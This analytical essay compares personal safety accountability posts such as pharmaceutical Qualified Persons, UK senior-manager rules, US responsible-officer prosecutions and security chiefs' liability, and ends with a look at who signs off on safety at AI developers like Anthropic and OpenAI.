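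Comparing the years before and after the requirement doesn't work much better, because both posts were introduced alongside other new rules. Countries that joined later, such as Spain and Portugal in 1986 and ten more states in 2004, adopted the posts at different times, which would normally make their effect easier to estimate. But these countries also adopted the EU's inspections, manufacturing standards and authorisation rules, so any improvement could have come from those.

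Dangerous batches are also rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one batch in 100,000 is dangerous without QP certification and one in 200,000 with it. In a million batches under each system, we would expect ten dangerous batches without QPs and five with them. But if QPs made no difference, chance alone would split 15 dangerous batches at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. A study of two million batches could therefore easily fail to detect the effect of a requirement that halved the risk.

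There is no public record of much of what a good QP prevents. When a QP refuses a batch, the factory records the refusal in its own files. A production manager who knows that the QP will read the mixer's log may scrap a bad batch before the QP sees it, and then even the factory has no record that the QP made a difference. A researcher could have an independent laboratory test the refused batches from a random sample of factories. The tests would show how many were dangerous, but not how many the companies would have released without a QP.

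Inspection findings are a poor measure of whether QPs and QPPVs make medicines safer. Inspectors grade each deficiency as critical, major or minor, and a count of findings about QPs or QPPVs shows how often inspectors catch them breaking the rules, not how much harm they prevent. EMA's 2009 procedure for pharmacovigilance inspections, which Carr (2014) quotes in *Roche Registration Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State*, prioritises companies according to the risk to public health, how widely patients use their products and how many products they sell, so the rate of findings among inspected companies doesn't apply to the others. The count also depends on how inspectors categorise each problem, since they could record the same lost reports as a failure of the QPPV's oversight or of the department that lost them.

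Two failures that occurred with the posts in place are more informative, although they can only show what qualified persons miss.

### Roche's unassessed reports

In January 2012, MHRA began a routine inspection at the British headquarters of Roche, the Swiss drug company. During the inspection, the company identified about 80,000 reports, including 15,161 reports of deaths, that nobody had assessed for suspected adverse reactions, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012). The inspectors also found problems with how Roche evaluated and reported about 23,000 suspected reactions from its other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

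The number of deaths is less alarming than it seems because it includes deaths from any cause. The 80,000 reports came from a programme that helped American patients with insurance and payment. It recorded every death among those patients, partly because it managed reimbursement and the shipment of medicines. EMA did not know how many of the deaths were related to a medicine, or whether doctors had already reported some of them by another route. Roche later gave a smaller total, which the authorities had not yet verified when EMA made its announcement.

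Genentech, an American company in the Roche group, ran the programme with contractors. MHRA concluded that Genentech and one contractor had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on. In 2013 Genentech found about 1.2 million more records from the programme.

Roche had a QPPV throughout. He started in June 2011, about seven months before the inspectors arrived, and was still in post in January 2014, when he gave evidence for the company in a court case about the inspections.

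A QPPV could have found out about the programme in an afternoon by asking every company in the group which of its activities involve talking to patients and where calls about side effects go. Reading 1.2 million records would have been impossible, but these questions would have revealed the problem if the insurance helpline wasn't passing such calls on.

It isn't public whether Roche's QPPV, or a predecessor, ever asked, because EMA treats everything in the procedure as confidential, according to its *Infringement procedure against Roche*. The answer would greatly affect how much blame the QPPV deserves. A QPPV who asked and got a false answer from an affiliate was in much the same position as a QP given a forged log. One who never asked neglected a central part of the job, although seven months is not long to learn the system of a company that size.

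The EU responded with an infringement procedure against the company. EMA opened it on 23 October 2012, at the Commission's request, to investigate whether Roche had broken its pharmacovigilance obligations for 19 medicines. It was the first case under a 2007 regulation that lets the Commission fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover. According to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, EMA finished its report in April 2014, the Commission returned the file for more investigation in July 2015, and EMA sent an updated report in July 2016.

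On 15 December 2017, more than five years after the procedure began, the Commission announced in *Pharma investigations* (2017) that it had closed the case without penalty. European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* reports that the Commission never sent Roche a statement of objections, which would have set out formal charges. Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017) reports that the Commission was satisfied because Roche had accepted the findings, corrected the deficiencies and promised long-term improvements. But when MHRA inspected again in October and November 2013, it recorded two critical, two major and at least two minor findings. It told EMA that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the agreed corrections, according to Carr.

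EMA found no important new safety concerns in the additional data and did not change the marketing authorisations, but Roche couldn't have known that while the reports were unread. The case is strong evidence that a company can have a QPPV and still overlook an enormous source of safety reports until an inspector visits. We can learn almost nothing from it about how many patients a more inquisitive QPPV would protect, because finding these reports earlier may not have protected anyone.

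### Valsartan

The QPs who certified valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, had much less chance of finding the impurity in it. In June 2018 a manufacturer told regulators that its valsartan contained NDMA, according to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025). NDMA is one of the nitrosamines, chemicals that probably cause cancer in humans, judging by animal studies.

The impurity formed while factories were making the active substance. They used sodium nitrite to destroy leftover azide, a reactive chemical from an earlier step. The mixture also contained a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine, which can react with nitrite to form NDMA. The approved tests did not cover NDMA, so a contaminated batch could pass all of them and a QP could properly certify it.

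The contamination lasted for years. An EMA presentation gives a worst-case estimate of the cancer risk from valsartan made by one supplier, the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai. The estimate assumes four years of exposure to the highest levels of a related impurity, NDEA, and six years of exposure to NDMA, between 2011 and 2018. The extra lifetime risk was 29.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3,400, which is roughly 30 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that regulators later set for nitrosamines in these medicines.

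Pharmacovigilance would not have found it either. If a million patients had all had the worst-case exposure, about 295 would have developed cancer because of it. The same presentation gives the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer as one in two, so about 500,000 of the million would have developed cancer anyway. Doctors could not have told which patients were the extra 295, and searching the safety database would have been hopeless, especially as many of them would have fallen ill long after taking the tablets.

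Regulators published their own account of the lessons in June 2020. According to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, nobody had previously recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in the sartan class of medicines. The regulators recommended clarifying the responsibilities of the companies involved in making a medicine, and changing the guidance on impurities and GMP. By April 2025 they had dealt with most of the recommendations.

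"Not previously recognised" is a convenient explanation for regulators, who had approved these medicines themselves. The drug industry's federation, EFPIA, gave a somewhat different one in comments published in EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020). It thought that a manufacturer had been unaware of the risk, and that proper use of the international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities would have prevented the problem. EFPIA has an interest in arguing that the existing rules were good enough, and it concedes that this guideline did not exist when companies developed the sartans. But it has a point, because identifying the risk required someone to apply existing knowledge to this particular process. Chemists had known for decades that nitrite and amines like this one can produce nitrosamines.

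A QP was often badly placed to do that, because the details of how a supplier makes an active substance may be a trade secret. The supplier can show them to the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), which issues a certificate that the buyer relies on. After the discovery, EDQM suspended many of its certificates for valsartan and two related substances. Its specialists had missed the danger despite having access to manufacturing details that QPs who relied on the certificate might never have seen.

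Audits didn't necessarily fill the gap. AESGP, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, complained in comments collected by EMA that suppliers sometimes refuse audits by small customers, resist visits of even two days, restrict access to documents or charge fees of, for example, £5,000. EFPIA wanted a rule requiring certificate holders to give their customers more information. Both groups represented companies that had sold or might sell contaminated medicines, but a supplier with hundreds of customers would plausibly behave like this.

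A QP could have asked for an NDMA test if they had the full recipe, a good chemist and some reason for suspicion, but a QP who had only a certificate, an acceptable audit report and normal test results had no particular reason to ask. A QP who refused to certify any medicine on that evidence alone would have had to refuse a large share of all medicines with a bought-in ingredient.

QPs became useful once regulators had set limits for nitrosamines, because QPs then had to refuse any batch that exceeded the limits. In September 2019 the authorities asked companies to check every medicine with a chemically made active substance, and in 2020 the EU suspended the stomach medicine ranitidine because of the nitrosamine NDMA. The QP system is a good way to check every later batch for a known risk, but somebody else usually has to discover the risk first.

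### The United States

In the United States, a company's quality control unit decides whether to release each batch, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve or register the person who signs for the batch.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves or rejects a batch | A QP | The quality control unit |
| Does the regulator know the person's name beforehand? | Yes | The rules do not require it |
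| Qualifications | Degree subjects and practical experience set by law | Education, training and experience suited to the task |
| Review of production records before release | Required | Required |
| Named person for safety monitoring | QPPV | No equivalent post |

The United States also holds individuals accountable to some extent. An employee signs the batch records, so an investigator can find out who approved a batch. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a breach of food and drug law, even if the manager did not know about it. Comparing the EU with the United States therefore tests the effect of having a registered certifier with set qualifications, but provides little evidence about the effect of personal accountability in general.

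Under an agreement that began operating in 2017, the EU and the US closely assessed each other's systems of factory inspection. Since July 2019 the FDA has recognised the authorities of all EU member states for inspections of most human medicines, and the EU relies on FDA inspections in return.

In effect, the EU accepts that factories without QPs can meet manufacturing standards equivalent to its own. This is fairly good evidence that good manufacturing doesn't require a QP. It is weaker evidence that the post adds nothing, because the two sides compared laws and inspectorates and did not count defective batches. The EU has also never dropped the requirement that a QP certify American imports.

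Recall figures can be badly misleading, although they look like a more direct measure. Suppose two countries each make 100 bad batches a year. In the first, factories stop 80 of them, and the authorities find and recall 15 of the 20 that reach pharmacies. In the second, factories stop only 60, and the authorities find and recall 15 of the 40 that reach pharmacies. Both countries report 15 recalls, but patients use 5 bad batches in the first and 25 in the second. Real figures are even harder to compare, because countries differ in what they classify as a recall, how hard they look for defects and where they buy their medicines. In the EU, several national authorities may also recall the same batch.

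Valsartan is a better comparison because Zhejiang Huahai's product reached both markets. American companies began to recall it in July 2018, the same month the EU started its review. Until then, neither the QPs in Europe nor the quality units in America had stopped it. Neither side was testing for the hazard, and it made no visible difference who signed. The result might be different for more ordinary errors, such as badly mixed powder, but there seems to be no good comparison of those.

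### Are the posts worth having?

Supporters of the posts make three claims, with uneven evidence. The first is that the regulator always has someone to contact. This worked in the Roche case, where MHRA wrote directly to the QPPV in July 2013 about the second inspection. But an American company also has staff who answer the FDA's letters, so the post probably saves some time in an emergency and reduces confusion about who has to reply. The contact also represents the company. Roche told the High Court in evidence that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without question, hoping to influence the tone of the final report. That may speed up corrections, but it isn't how people usually expect an independent professional to behave.

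Another claim is that the register shows who made the decision. This helps if a QP ignored a warning in the mixer's log, because an investigator knows whom to ask. It would help less with valsartan, because the registers would list many QPs who had applied the approved tests correctly.

The best argument for the QP is that a professional can refuse to release a batch. An American quality unit can reject a batch too, but a QP has a legal duty that a manager can't cancel, and could lose their qualification for failing in it. How much this adds depends on how often companies would otherwise release bad batches. If they would release one in every 10,000 batches wrongly, and QPs prevented half of those releases, a factory that makes 500 batches a year would avoid one bad release every 40 years. Its managers could reasonably think that the QP had never made a difference. Across 1,000 such factories,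 though, QPs would keep 25 bad batches a year from reaching patients. These numbers are guesses, but they show how the requirement could be worthwhile even if hardly anyone who works with a QP ever sees it prevent harm.

Critics reply that the QP signs off a process that other people control. The valsartan case supports this criticism, and the Roche case supports a similar one of the QPPV, who is responsible for a system that may include an insurance helpline on another continent. But the same objection applies to quality units, inspectors and company directors, because no individual controls a modern supply chain. The objection is a better argument for giving qualified persons access to details of suppliers' manufacturing processes and affiliates' data than for abolishing the posts.

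The QP probably makes medicines somewhat safer when there is a written standard, the evidence reaches the QP, and the company might be tempted to release a batch that fails the standard. The post adds very little protection against hazards that nobody has thought to test for. The case for the QPPV is weaker, because the QPPV has no batch to refuse and much of the benefit could come from the reporting duties, which would bind the company even if the law did not require a named person. Both posts also depend heavily on inspectors. In Roche's case, within weeks, inspectors exposed a gap that the company had not dealt with under its own QPPV.

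## Does personal liability make the person who signs more careful?

Too few cases against QPs are public to show how the threat of a sanction affects them. There is somewhat more evidence from banking, American food and drug law and corporate cybersecurity, where individuals have also been held personally responsible for failures.

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit misconduct or profit from it, but could have prevented it. A gatekeeper can stop misconduct by withholding cooperation that the wrongdoer needs, as an accountant does by refusing to approve false accounts. A QP fits this definition because the company can't lawfully sell a batch without the QP's certification.

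A gatekeeper, such as a QP, can be easier to deter than the wrongdoer. If a company saves €1 million by shipping a bad batch, a fine must be large and likely enough to outweigh that gain. The QP receives a salary and none of the €1 million, so a smaller threat may be enough to deter them.

According to Kraakman, gatekeeper liability suits serious misconduct that ordinary penalties don't deter. It also needs a gatekeeper who lacks sufficient private reasons to refuse to cooperate, who can stop the misconduct whatever the wrongdoer wants, and who can detect it at a reasonable cost. It fails if the company can hide the evidence from the gatekeeper or find a more lenient one. The QPs who certified contaminated valsartan were poor gatekeepers for that hazard because many of them lacked the information to detect it.

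Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers would want to be gatekeepers and whether clients would let them. A client with its own legal department can compare outside firms and replace one that objects, so a willing lawyer may still have little power. An employed QP is in a weaker position than most outside gatekeepers because they depend on a single employer.

### A model of refusal

This model is an illustration with invented figures. An officer who cares only about their own costs has to decide whether to sign. Let p be the chance that the product has a harmful defect, d the chance that investigators trace the failure to the officer, and S the sanction, including lost earnings. K is what refusing costs the officer personally, such as a lost bonus or a damaged career. The expected cost of signing is p × d × S, so the officer refuses when

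p × d × S > K, or equivalently p > K ÷ (d × S).

| Situation | d | S | K | The officer refuses if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | €2 million | €100,000 | 10% |
| Refusing costs a fifth as much | 0.5 | €2 million | €20,000 | 2% |
| The sanction is five times larger | 0.5 | €10 million | €100,000 | 2% |
| Investigators always trace the failure | 1 | €2 million | €100,000 | 5% |
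| The officer has only €500,000 to lose | 0.5 | €500,000 | €100,000 | 40% |
| Investigators almost never trace the failure | 0.01 | €2 million | €100,000 | Never refuses |

Cutting K to a fifth has the same effect in the formula as multiplying S by five, but is easier to achieve. Few employees have €10 million to lose, and an employer or insurer may pay part of the sanction. A regulator that wants more refusals could therefore do better by protecting the officer's job and pay, which EU medicines law does unevenly, than by raising the sanction.

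The model leaves out professional duty. Many QPs would presumably refuse to certify a dangerous batch even if nobody could punish them, because they think it would be wrong. Liability then adds less than the formula suggests, and a small penalty could even weaken the sense of duty. In an experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000, some Israeli nurseries began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and lateness roughly doubled. A QP who could go to prison is in a very different position from a parent facing a small fine, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that any penalty is better than none.

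Officers can also be too cautious. Suppose a defective batch would do €50 million of harm and rejecting a good one would waste €1 million. Rejecting a batch is then worthwhile if the risk of a defect is above about 2%. If the regulator both cuts K to €20,000 and raises S to €10 million, the officer rejects any batch with a risk above 0.4%. They would reject a batch with a 1% risk, wasting about €1 million to avoid an expected €500,000 of harm. If the medicine is scarce, patients bear much of that loss.

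A worse problem is that liability gives the officer a reason to conceal failures. Once they have signed, they can no longer refuse, so they can reduce their expected sanction only by making a failure harder to trace. If they later discover a defect, reporting it makes it much more likely that the failure will be traced to them. An officer whose liability depends on what they knew also has a reason not to look for defects.

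Liability also affects who takes the job. It may deter careful candidates more than careless ones, who may not think about the risk. Higher pay can attract good candidates back, but it also attracts people who intend to leave before anything goes wrong.

### Senior managers in British finance

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers avoided accountability for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

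People in the most senior posts need a regulator's approval. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. In the model, the statement raises d, because an investigator can look up who was in charge of what, but it has little effect on K. Unlike QPs, senior managers set budgets and give orders, and most of the firm's business goes ahead without their signature.

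The main official evidence is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The regulator invited 140 firms to take a voluntary survey in early 2020, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

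Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. The bigger problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises about its own policy, and it advises some caution for that reason. The questions for senior managers also went to the person at each firm who oversaw the regime's introduction, and who therefore had a reason to think it had worked. The sample size matters less, since 117 randomly chosen managers would give a margin of error of about four percentage points around 94%.

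A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent. The share of bank employees who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but the surveyed population changed over those years, banks were carrying out other reforms, and there was no comparison group.

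Data on pay should be harder to distort. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. This practice rests on older rules, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to it.

The same evaluation partly supports the worries about over-caution and recruitment. Half the firms reported that the regime had increased risk aversion, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. A manager who delays a reckless loan and one who writes a long memo to justify an ordinary loan could both count as more risk-averse, so the figure doesn't show whether decisions improved. For 83% of firms, the regime had not made it difficult to fill senior posts. The others had trouble with jobs such as head of operations and chief risk officer, and some people the PRA consulted found it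 hard to recruit technology specialists from outside finance. The survey could not include people who had decided not to apply.

The figures below show what happened to the FCA's investigations of senior managers under the regime. They come from the FCA's answers to two freedom of information requests, one covering 2016 to 2020 and the other 2022 to 2024.

| Outcome for senior managers | 2016–2020 | 2022–2024 |
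|---|---|---|
| Fine or public censure | 1 | 2 |
| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Undertaking (a written promise to do or stop doing something) | 1 | 0 |
| No formal enforcement action | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 18 | 30 |

There were 69,805 approved senior managers in May 2020, and the FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, or about one for every 6,000. We can't use this ratio as d, the model's chance of being caught after a failure, because nobody knows how many failures there were. But a manager who looked at these figures would not expect a fine.

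Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, sees the low numbers as a sign that standards have improved without much aggressive enforcement, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. The FCA's chair told a House of Lords committee that many cases ended without action because the FCA used to investigate almost every case that came in, HSF Kramer report. If so, many of the 28 managers should perhaps never have been investigated. The FCA may have become better at choosing cases since then. According to Linklaters, 56% of all the enforcement cases it closed in 2025/26 led to action, up from 42% a year earlier, though those figures cover firms and individuals of every kind.

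Investigations are also slow. According to Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange*, the 101 investigations, again of all kinds, that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. A senior manager who did nothing wrong could spend five years under suspicion. For most people investigated, the investigation is the only penalty. Because careful managers are investigated as well as careless ones, the prospect of an investigation gives them little incentive to be careful and is a fairly good reason to turn down the job.

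The regime's most distinctive form of liability, the Duty of Responsibility, has apparently never produced a case. It lets a regulator penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, written ten years after the regime began, reports no cases under this duty.

Regulators have used the regime's conduct rules instead, often over dealings with whistleblowers or the authorities. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. According to Mondaq, the FCA later decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust £99,600, partly for failing to disclose that an American regulator had investigated and sanctioned him. The case closest to a safety officer's involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 a botched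 move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts, and in 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier.

The UK is now cutting the regime back, and the government and regulators want to halve its burden. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) argues from ten years of experience that several statutory requirements add paperwork without improving governance or conduct. Firms must issue certificates each year confirming that staff below senior level are fit for their jobs, and some respondents to the government's consultation complained that these had become a formality. The certificates cover people rather than batches of medicine, but they suggest that a signature can mean little when a firm has to produce thousands every year.

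On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish these certificates, which cover about 139,000 people. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) puts the saving at £133 million a year, which is nearly £1,000 per person. The FCA estimates that complying with the whole regime costs £434.5 million a year and expects the proposals to cut this by about 53%. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of appointments instead of seeking approval. The people in those posts would keep their personal duties, including the Duty of Responsibility. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the regulators intend to make the final rules in the second half of that year, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2*.

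The reform leaves unclear what counts as reasonable steps when an AI system makes the decisions. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance published in July 2026, found that accountability is harder to maintain when AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), it may still be clear which manager is accountable, but the manager will find it harder to show that anyone had meaningful control. No respondents to the review wanted to change the accountability model, though the review found that more guidance was needed.

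### American executives and the Park doctrine

A British regulator has to show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. American food and drug law requires less proof. Under *United States v. Park*, an executive can be convicted over a violation without having known about it. Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or Park doctrine, and the offence is normally a misdemeanour.

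The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, reasoning that executives can at least find out about such hazards, while the public is helpless against them.

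John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to Park about them. He left the problem to his subordinates, and a later inspection found rodents still there. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250. It also held that an executive can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

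This removes the incentive to stay ignorant, which the refusal model leaves out. An executive gains nothing by avoiding inspection reports, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the executive knew about the problems. But the fine was trivial, and with S that low, the model predicts no change in behaviour unless executives care about the conviction itself.

Later sentences have sometimes been much harsher. Four executives of the medical device company Synthes went to prison for five to nine months after the company ran unauthorised trials of a bone cement, during which patients died. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company, to three months each in prison after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people. The DeCosters had not known that the eggs were contaminated, but the judge found that they had ignored poor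 conditions on their farms. An appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one in 2016.

No well-known study measures whether the doctrine makes food or medicines safer. Prosecutions are rare and prosecutors choose the worst cases, so comparing prosecuted companies with others would be misleading. A prosecution also tends to come with a recall, lawsuits and a fine for the company (the DeCosters' firm paid $6.8 million), any of which could make competitors more careful.

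At least one company offended again after its executives were convicted. In 2007 three top executives of Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the drug's misleading marketing. They agreed to pay $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for years. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to felonies it had committed from 2007 to 2017. We can't tell from one company how many others the convictions deterred, but Purdue's remaining managers had more reason than anyone to heed the warning.

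### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

A company's chief information security officer has a job quite like the QPPV's, because both are responsible for a system that other people run and pay for, and both are likely to face questions when it fails. Two American cases made many security officers worry about personal liability.

In November 2016 hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken the company's data, in a breach that affected about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission about ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a scheme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's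 investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan for covering up a breach, not for running a poor security system. The case illustrates the concealment problem, because the breach had already happened and reporting it would have exposed both him and the company. Punishing the cover-up separately, as Britain's current rules do for QPPVs, means that hiding a failure carries a heavier penalty than admitting it.

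The SolarWinds case came closer to punishing weak security. Hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software updates that as many as 18,000 of the company's customers installed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, claiming they had misled investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, but let the commission pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so Brown paid no penalty, but he had been a defendant for two years.

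The claim that survived longest concerned a specific public statement. A security chief may respond by checking such statements more carefully or by making them vaguer. The signer can't make a certificate vaguer if its wording is fixed, as the QP's is.

Surveys suggest that security chiefs noticed these cases. Proofpoint polled 1,600 of them in 2024, and 66% were worried about personal liability, up from 62% a year earlier. Another 2024 survey, for BlackFog, covered 400 security decision-makers in the US and UK. About 70% said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. Both companies sell security products, and alarming figures help them get attention. People who dislike the risk may also still stay in the job. A better study would track resignations, rejected job offers and pay before and after October 2022, and compare security chiefs with other technology executives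 who did not face the same threat.

### What researchers have measured

| Claimed effect of personal liability | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators penalise more individuals | Measured, in FCA counts | 3 fines or censures and 1 ban in 48 closed cases |
| Firms cut more bonuses after failures | Measured, in PRA data | No added effect confirmed |
| Managers behave more responsibly | Reported by managers, firms and bank staff | Most say yes |
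| Managers become more risk-averse | Reported by firms | Half say yes |
| Good candidates avoid the job | Reported by firms and security chiefs | Many worry, but most British financial firms could fill their posts |
| Officers hide failures to protect themselves | Individual cases | It happens, but nobody knows how often |
| Fewer customers or patients come to harm | Assumed | No direct measurement |

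The regime in British finance applied to banks from 2016, insurers from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019. Researchers could therefore compare complaints, losses and rule breaches at firms already covered with those at firms not yet covered. The PRA did not do this in its evaluation. The firms differ in many other ways, but the comparison would still be more informative than asking managers whether they behave better.

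All three examples mainly increase the penalty for a failure or the chance of tracing it to someone. None shows what happens when the person who signs has much less to lose by refusing, although under the model this could work just as well. A regulator could test this by choosing half of firms at random and guaranteeing their officers two years' pay if they lose their jobs after refusing to sign. Independent experts could then review what officers in both groups had refused and approved, to see whether the guarantee led officers to stop more of the dangerous products or just to refuse more products overall.

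## Who answers for safety at AI developers today?

The closest equivalent to a QP at a frontier AI developer is probably the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic created the post itself, and no law requires it. Other developers divide the work among committees, executives and boards. AI laws put most of their duties on companies, although European rules come close to requiring a responsible executive. Other technology law already requires companies to name an individual to regulators.

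### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for carrying out the policy, including making sure the work has enough resources. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also receives reports of possible breaches, decides how to interpret the policy, and proposes changes to it.

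On paper, the RSO has a lot of power. The RSO's approval can also cover the development of a model, whereas a QP sees a batch only after the factory has made it. The RSO can apparently refuse approval too, which goes further than the QPPV's authority to "influence" a system.

The main document the RSO approves is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Staff draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

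Joint approval suggests that either the RSO or the chief executive can block a plan, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement. If the RSO wants three more weeks of testing and the chief executive wants to release the model now, the release should wait. But the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove them or whom they report to, so it does not rule out replacing them with someone who will approve the release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who can choose some of the directors, receive the decision and the internal feedback only after the approval.

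The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks. An extra check is sensible here because any developer can argue that its model adds little to the danger its competitors already create. A QP can't use this kind of comparison to justify certifying a substandard batch.

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Both are co-founders, which probably makes them harder to ignore or fire than an ordinary employee. But both also had senior jobs building the models whose development the RSO approves. EU medicines law allows a similar overlap, since the head of manufacturing can be a qualified person.

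It is less clear who holds the post now. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work, but he did not call himself the RSO. By contrast, an inspector could look up the name of a company's QP.

Anthropic has added several checks on the post. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one director receives reports about the RSO's own conduct. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes. Without such a request, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers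 a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. In its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

The RSO also helps write the standard they apply. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes were minor clarifications, and frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast. But a QP who finds a limit too strict has to wait for the company to persuade a regulator to change it.

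### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI gives the comparable work to a group. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a major release until the company resolves its safety concerns. No individual on the advisory group can stop a release by refusing to sign.

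The group's leadership rotates in one-year terms, a spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said it wanted to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation could keep a chair from growing too comfortable with management, but a chair who accepts a risk may have left the role before anyone discovers whether that was a mistake.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. The framework assigns responsibility to two companies instead of to a person. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Several officials may propose changes to the framework, including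 the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, but none of them is answerable for all of it.

The framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what might invalidate that judgement. This resembles the reasoning behind a QP's certificate, but the framework does not require a particular person to sign it.

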